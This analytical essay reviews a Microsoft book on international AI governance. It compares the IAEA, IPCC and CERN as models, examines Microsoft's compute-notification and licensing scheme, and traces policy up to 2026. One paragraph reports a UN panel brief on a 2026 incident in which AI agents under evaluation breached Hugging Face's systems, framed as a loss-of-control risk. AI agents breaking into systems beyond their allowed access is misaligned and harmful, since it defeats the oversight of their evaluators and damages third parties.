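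Findlay, writing before these events, advised against letting any single state block an AI agreement. His example is the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which cannot enter into force until every country on an "essential" list has ratified it. Negotiators wanted to bind every state that had tested a nuclear weapon or might do so, but they ended up giving India, Egypt, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan the power to block the treaty. The United States and China, which he does not mention here, have not ratified it either. The treaty's organisation therefore operates provisionally and cannot inspect the site of a suspected test. For AI, Findlay would start with most of the key players rather than wait for all of them. The events in Iran complicate this advice, because no state has a veto on the IAEA's board, but the board still depends on the Security Council, where the permanent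 members do.

Findlay also wants to avoid a permanent division of states into "haves" and "have nots". That would be fairer, but it is hard to reconcile with how the IAEA came about. The United States and the Soviet Union backed a system that exempted their own arsenals, and they might not have backed a stricter one. To follow his advice, the countries furthest ahead in AI would have to accept the same checks on their developers as everyone else.

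Findlay thinks the IAEA was wrong to keep companies at a distance from the start. Governments ran almost all nuclear activity in the 1950s, so the agency dealt with diplomats and national officials. Companies in turn saw the agency as an intrusion, and uranium miners lobbied their governments to exempt natural uranium from safeguards. In AI, a few corporations hold much of the expertise, so he would involve them from the earliest stage. He suggests looking at the International Labour Organization, where employers and trade unions have seats beside governments. But AI companies with seats could also use them to ask for exemptions, as the uranium miners did through their governments.

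Findlay himself gives the main reason to doubt the comparison. Making a nuclear weapon requires mining, processing and enriching uranium, shaping it into an explosive and mounting it on a delivery system. Each stage is difficult and gives inspectors something to find. An AI model is a file that people can copy, and any citizen of any state could misuse one, so Findlay thinks AI could be even harder to govern than nuclear technology. AI's closest physical equivalent is the computing capacity needed to train large models, but inspecting it would reveal little about copies that already exist.

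An AI inspectorate would also need steady funding. The IAEA's regular budget has not grown in real terms since 1985, although its duties have expanded, and the United States pays up to a quarter of that budget.

### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC has no inspectors, and its influence depends on whether governments accept its account of the science. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988. According to Diana Liverman and Youba Sokona, it became an intergovernmental body partly because countries such as the United States wanted some control over the assessments. Governments elect a bureau of 34 scientists to manage the work, and a report then goes through these stages:

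1. Experts nominated by governments and the bureau meet to draft an outline, which government delegates approve.
2. Governments, and to a lesser extent the bureau, nominate authors. Those who make the selection look first for expertise, but also for a balance of gender, region and discipline. Each chapter has two or three coordinating lead authors and 10 to 20 lead authors.
3. The authors meet about four times, usually for a week. They review the published research and write a first draft, on which other experts comment.
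4. The authors revise the draft and send it to governments for comment.
5. The authors complete the report, and some of them write a much shorter Summary for Policymakers.
6. Government delegates approve the summary sentence by sentence, in sessions where negotiators and scientists work around the clock for days.

A major report can take up to four years, and the IPCC does not pay its authors. For the latest report on climate impacts, they cited 34,000 articles and responded to 62,000 review comments. The IPCC publishes a set of reports every five to seven years. The first set ran to about 1,000 pages and the latest to more than 10,000.

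Politics affects the IPCC's work at several points. Countries make side deals to get their scientists elected to the bureau. Some send long comments that are mostly constructive but clearly aim to limit the conclusions, and some object to any discussion of fairness as unscientific. Delegates sometimes tone down the summary, and scientists sometimes censor themselves in anticipation. The IPCC also avoids assessing the responsibility of particular countries or companies for emissions. An AI panel modeled on the IPCC might find it hard to write plainly about a named developer.

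Government approval also has benefits. Governments requested the IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and many countries, cities and companies later cited it in their climate commitments. But Liverman and Sokona attribute much of this influence to the IPCC's link with the UN climate convention, where governments negotiate over the scientists' findings. They warn that calls for similar panels on AI and other subjects "sometimes idealize or misunderstand the IPCC". Governments have acted far too slowly, even if the IPCC ended serious debate about whether to act, as the Taipei Times commentary claimed. Annual greenhouse gas emissions rose from about 38 gigatonnes in 1988 to almost 55 in 2022.

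Liverman and Sokona ask whether the most important knowledge about AI is in open, peer-reviewed literature. Often it is not, because developers test their own systems and choose what to publish. Liverman and Sokona also ask how a panel could use what companies and defence agencies know without conflicts of interest or security risks, and whether it could rely on unanimous government approval.

### Two scientific assessments of AI

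Two international assessments now do some of what people wanted from an "IPCC for AI", though neither uses the IPCC's approval process. The International AI Safety Report grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a UN body. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
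|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the authors | The bureau, mostly from government nominees | The chair recruits the writers; governments nominate an advisory panel | The Secretary-General proposes 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, they approve the summary sentence by sentence | No, their nominees comment and the writers decide | No, they give their views in meetings with the panel |
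| How often it reports | Every five to seven years, plus special reports | Full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates between them | Once a year, plus briefs on particular subjects |

The UN General Assembly resolution that created the panel, *A/RES/79/325* (2025), calls for an annual summary that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", almost the same wording as the IPCC's. The panel will present the summary to a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It will also update governments up to twice a year to hear their views, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The panel's mandate, as described in its *Preliminary Report* (2026), includes documenting disagreements among scientists as well as consensus. This should help it avoid the IPCC's long struggles to find wording everyone can accept.

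The panel has worked quickly. It first met in March 2026 and released the preliminary report on 1 July, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). On 21 September it published a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping the incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. It also named the companies involved, which the IPCC avoids doing when it assesses responsibility for emissions. The IPCC's process could not have produced such a document within a few months.

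The disadvantage of this speed is that governments have less reason to feel bound by the findings. The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, Euronews (2026) reported, but the United States, home to OpenAI and several other leading developers, voted against it. The UN had selected the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. According to the Inquirer, an American representative called the selection "nontransparent" and said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington notes that the members come from companies and governments as well as universities, so the question about conflicts of interest applies to this panel too.

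Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments that take political realities into account, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. The two AI assessments give more weight to scientific independence, which seems right for a field where a finding can be out of date within months. They still lack a counterpart to the climate convention, because the Global Dialogue is a non-binding forum for discussion.

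### CERN's rules and what they would mean for AI

CERN's members pay for research they want to do together, so it has less need to win over reluctant governments. Twelve European countries founded the laboratory in 1954 to build accelerators none could afford alone and to bring together peoples who had recently been at war. It had 23 member states when Christopher Llewellyn Smith wrote, and Estonia and Slovenia have since joined. More than 13,000 physicists from around the world use its facilities.

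Each member pays a share of the budget in proportion to its average national income over the previous three years, up to a maximum. The cap keeps the largest contributors from feeling that they carry the main burden without gaining more influence. Members pay in cash, and CERN buys what it needs through open bidding. Llewellyn Smith contrasts this with ITER, the international fusion reactor, where members mainly contribute equipment. ITER's members have split the manufacture of some large components between suppliers in different countries, which has caused technical problems and raised costs. CERN still tries to spread its spending. If the lowest bid comes from a country that already gets its fair share of contracts, the two lowest bidders from countries that do not may match the price, provided their bids were within 20% of it.

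Each country sends two delegates to the governing council, typically an official and a scientist. The council must agree unanimously to admit new members, approve major projects or change the founding convention. A two-thirds majority can in principle decide almost everything else, though delegates usually negotiate until they agree. The finance committee's recommendations also need the support of countries that together pay 70% of the contributions, so small contributors cannot outvote the large ones. The director general may not take instructions from any government.

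The convention also bars CERN from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its results or make them generally available. These rules suit particle physics, where a discovery has little immediate military or commercial value. They would be much harder to apply to AI, because publishing everything about a powerful model would also make it available to people who want to misuse it. Keeping models secret would remove part of what makes CERN an attractive example. Llewellyn Smith says that independence and accessibility will be critical for an AI organisation, but does not say how much it should publish.

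He expects an AI body to consist mostly of staff and computing power, which it could acquire far faster than CERN can build an accelerator. He therefore sees an advantage in attaching it to an existing organisation that can supply the administration, as Germany's DESY laboratory did for a large X-ray laser. A neutral parent organisation such as UNESCO could make it easier for rivals to join. UNESCO helped to found SESAME, a research centre in the Middle East whose members include Iran, Israel and Palestine.

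Llewellyn Smith would take cash from governments and buy computing by open tender. He notes that using a single supplier would make the equipment more compatible but would raise the question of what other members get back for their money. He suggests that companies could become observers or have some kind of associate status. At CERN, observers speak only when the president of the council invites them to, while associate members can speak freely but not vote. Either arrangement would give companies less power than the International Labour Organization gives employers, who vote alongside governments.

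CERN is a better guide to running a shared AI laboratory than to governing AI, although Llewellyn Smith addresses his lessons to a body "charged with governing AI". CERN's members chose to join, and it has no authority over physicists who work elsewhere. A public AI laboratory could give researchers in poorer countries access to computing power and let scientists study safety without depending on a company, but private developers could carry on as before.

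## What Microsoft proposed, how it was received and what followed

Microsoft's own plan, unlike a shared laboratory, would place duties on private developers. In the book's opening chapter, Microsoft proposes that developers of the most capable models notify their governments before training and, later, meet agreed safety standards. It also proposes duties for compute providers, companies such as Microsoft that rent out the large computing capacity such training needs.

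### The scheme for highly capable models

The scheme begins with sharing information, and adds approvals and licences once governments have standards to apply:

1. AI safety institutes in different countries agree with outside experts on which risks matter most, how to test for them and which models need extra scrutiny. Until better measures exist, they would probably use a training compute threshold, an amount of computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs).
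2. A developer that plans to train a model above the threshold notifies its home government and explains how it is assessing and reducing the risks.
3. Compute providers carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do. A provider asks the developer for proof of notification, and tells its own government when it gives a customer access to a very large amount of computing capacity.
4. Governments share this information under an international agreement and match developers' notifications with providers' reports.
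5. Once the institutes have agreed on standards, developers also have to apply safety and security measures and may have to pass tests for serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The home government or an accredited assessor approves the model, and other countries can accept that approval.
6. Compute providers need a licence from their home government, which depends on customer checks and secure facilities. They may train or host highly capable models only for approved developers.

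The fourth step is meant to expose developers that fail to notify, because the provider's report would have no matching notification. This is an independent check only if the developer and the provider are separate companies, since a developer with its own data centres would submit both the notification and the report. Google trains its models on its own machines, and Microsoft could do the same.

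Under Microsoft's proposal, countries would set standards together and enforce them at home, as they do in aviation and banking. Microsoft expects this to reassure governments that worry about foreign inspectors leaking sensitive information. But each government would judge its own companies, and other governments would rely on its judgment. Microsoft's proposed steps do not include audits of the governments themselves, which ICAO and the FATF use to find weak regulators.

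### A training run across a border

When the book came out, the American threshold for training compute was ten times the European one. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 FLOPs. The EU's AI Act used 10^25 FLOPs to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk".

Suppose a developer in France trains a model with 5×10^25 FLOPs on rented machines in the United States. The provider could estimate that figure from its own records. If the developer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40% of their capacity, the chips perform 4×10^18 operations a second, or about 5×10^25 over 145 days.

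Suppose also that each country applies its own threshold to compute providers as well as developers. The training run is five times the EU threshold, so the French developer has to notify the European authorities. But it is half the US threshold, so the US provider doesn't have to report it, and the European authorities have no provider report to check the notification against.

If the developer is American and the provider European, the provider reports the model but the developer has no duty to report it at home. Officials would then have to work out whether the developer had broken a rule or was following a different one. A common threshold of 10^25 would produce two matching reports, while a common threshold of 10^26 would produce none, so the scheme would miss the model.

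The developer could also split the work among six providers. Each would handle about 8×10^24 FLOPs, below even the EU threshold. To catch this, governments would have to set a lower threshold for providers than for developers and add up the amounts reported.

### A common code and wider access

Microsoft's proposal for regulatory interoperability builds on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which the G7 agreed on in October 2023 through talks called the Hiroshima AI Process. The code has 11 broad actions, which countries could easily interpret in different ways. Microsoft therefore supported a plan for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to develop a framework for companies to report how they apply the code. Governments could refer to the framework when writing their own rules, and might eventually recognise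 each other's assessments. Microsoft wanted a pilot in 2024 because national rules are harder to align after countries have settled them.

To make progress inclusive, Microsoft calls for governments, international bodies and companies to pay for wider access to computing capacity, models and training in AI skills. One of its examples is a regional development bank's project to build a network of computing centres, starting in Chile and the Dominican Republic. Microsoft also lists its own investments, including more than $17.5 billion for data centres in Australia, the United Kingdom, Europe and Japan. These are commercial investments in mostly rich places, so they are weak evidence that poorer countries will gain access.

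### A quiet reception

The book received little press attention. On publication, the legal news service Law360 ran a short notice, *Microsoft Outlines AI Global Governance Goals*, which mentions the outside contributors and Microsoft's own views but does not review the book. In October 2024 the trade site PYMNTS republished the opening of Microsoft's announcement, crediting Smith and Crampton but changing much of the wording.

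It is unclear how often scholars have cited the book or whether officials have used it. Microsoft found audiences for it at the discussions that led to the September 2024 revision, but in its account of them it names no law or official document that drew on the book. The book's influence at the UN is also hard to judge because Crampton sat on the UN advisory body in a personal capacity, and her ideas could have reached the UN without anyone there reading the book.

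### Objections to licensing and compute oversight

The main objections are to licensing and compute oversight in general and were not made in response to this book. Microsoft itself acknowledges three of the difficulties: outdated thresholds, customers' privacy and national sovereignty. Concerns about established companies and open models come from the wider debate.

One objection to licensing is that it favours established companies, which can spread the cost of tests, paperwork and legal advice over far more revenue than small ones can. Supporters reply that a high threshold exempts small developers, because anyone who can pay for a run of 5×10^25 FLOPs can also pay for a safety assessment. That is a good answer for developers, at least while the threshold stays high, but it is less convincing for compute providers. Under Microsoft's plan, a small cloud company would need a licence even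 to host a highly capable model that someone else had trained. If the company decided the licence was not worth the cost, Microsoft would have one fewer competitor. Microsoft's commercial interest is a reason for someone else to decide what a licence requires, but it does not show that the proposal is wrong, since the plan would also impose real duties on Microsoft.

Some developers release open models by publishing their weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and remove its safeguards. Requiring working safeguards for approval could therefore make it very hard to publish the most capable models. Researchers and companies in poorer countries would lose some of the access that Microsoft's third outcome is supposed to give them. Microsoft replies that developers may need to release the most advanced models carefully until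 they have dealt with the added risks. Less capable models would stay open, but the restriction would apply to the models that are most valuable to have access to. Provider checks would also do little about a dangerous model that people had already downloaded.

Customers do not want their cloud provider examining their work. A provider can usually recognise a very large training run from the number of chips and the time used, without reading the customer's data. But the size and timing of a run are commercial secrets too, and a developer that rents machines from Microsoft may also compete with it. Microsoft says in an endnote that notification and customer checks "require careful calibration" for this reason, citing *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Heim and colleagues.

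**Sovereignty.** The same endnote mentions governments' worries about sovereignty and national competitiveness. Microsoft responds that developers would deal with their home governments, which would exchange only high-level information. That protects countries with their own data centres better than it protects those that rent capacity abroad. A country that rents would depend on a foreign government to license its provider, and that government could use the arrangement for purposes unrelated to safety.

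If new methods let developers reach the same capabilities with a tenth of the computation, the model in the example above would need only 5×10^24 FLOPs and would fall below both thresholds. Microsoft expects governments to revise the thresholds and eventually supplement or replace them with direct tests of what models can do. Such tests would be a better basis for approving a release, but a duty to notify before training will still have to rely on the planned amount of computation or a forecast of the model's abilities, because there is no model to test yet.

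### The institutes and the Hiroshima reports since 2024

Several of Microsoft's proposals were already under way when it published them. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and the G7 had asked the OECD in March 2024 to work on monitoring the Hiroshima code. Later progress on the institutes or the monitoring is therefore weak evidence that the book had any influence.

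The institutes launched their network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said it was building on a declaration from the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May, four days after Microsoft's book appeared. Diplomats do not usually agree on a text in four days, so the book is unlikely to have prompted the declaration. By the first meeting, members had carried out a joint testing exercise and agreed on a statement about assessing risks, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

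In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The news service MLex reported the new name under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

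The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it completed its first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is close to the testing work Microsoft wanted from the institutes, but it offers guidance, whereas Microsoft also wanted them to write standards that governments would enforce.

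Microsoft had hoped for a pilot of the Hiroshima reporting framework in 2024. The OECD fully launched the framework in February 2025, and organisations published 25 reports that year. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) reports that the OECD simplified the framework in May 2026, partly to attract smaller companies, and received 31 reports between June and September. Questions now combine tick-boxes with written explanations, which makes it easier to compare companies. But reporting is still voluntary, so a company with poor practices can choose not to report.

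*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), a study from the French research centre Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, reports that 80% of the framework's questions concern matters the EU rules also cover. Of those questions, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU rules, which is about 46% of all the questions. A company can therefore reuse much of its EU evidence in a Hiroshima report. But the overlap does not mean that EU regulators will accept a Hiroshima report as proof of compliance, which regulatory interoperability would require.

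### Notification and computing rules since 2024

The EU has gone furthest in requiring notification. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10^25 FLOPs, or of learning that it will. Developers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not require compute providers to file matching reports, so it lacks the cross-check in Microsoft's scheme. EU lawmakers had agreed on the Act in December 2023, five months before the book came out.

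The United States moved the other way in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order and ended its duty to notify at 10^26 FLOPs. The revocation also weakened the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, from January 2024, because the order was one of two on which the proposal rested. The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any foreign customer's transaction that could result in a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider could not escape the reporting duty by deliberately ignoring signs of such a transaction. The proposal's current status is unclear.

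Another American rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, came closer to Microsoft's idea of licensed providers. It would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Those limits could have risen if compute providers met strict security standards and agreed to report to the US government, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

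Customer checks have since returned as a tool of export control. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) made them a condition of certain licences to sell chips to China. It requires recipients to screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use, and applicants to list remote users connected with eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. American export controls had left a gap for cloud computing because the Commerce Department decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a third country that it could not have imported. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data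 centre that provides significant computing capacity to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the earlier example perform 16-bit operations, each counts for 16,000 units, so the limit is 750 chips. Running at 40% of capacity, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOPs. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. It also applies whether they are training a model or running one, because it measures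 capacity.

Data-centre operators now have strong reasons to identify their customers, as Microsoft proposed they should. But in Microsoft's scheme a developer would qualify by meeting safety standards. The US rule depends on where the developer's headquarters or parent company is, and an American developer could train a dangerous model without triggering it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing chip controls. The announcement mentions neither model safety nor Microsoft's book.

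The rule also makes it harder to widen access to computing. It adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers will divert them. Morrison Foerster reports that qualifying recipients are exempt if their headquarters or parent company is in the United States. American cloud companies, presumably including Microsoft, could therefore find it easier than local competitors to build data centres in those five countries.
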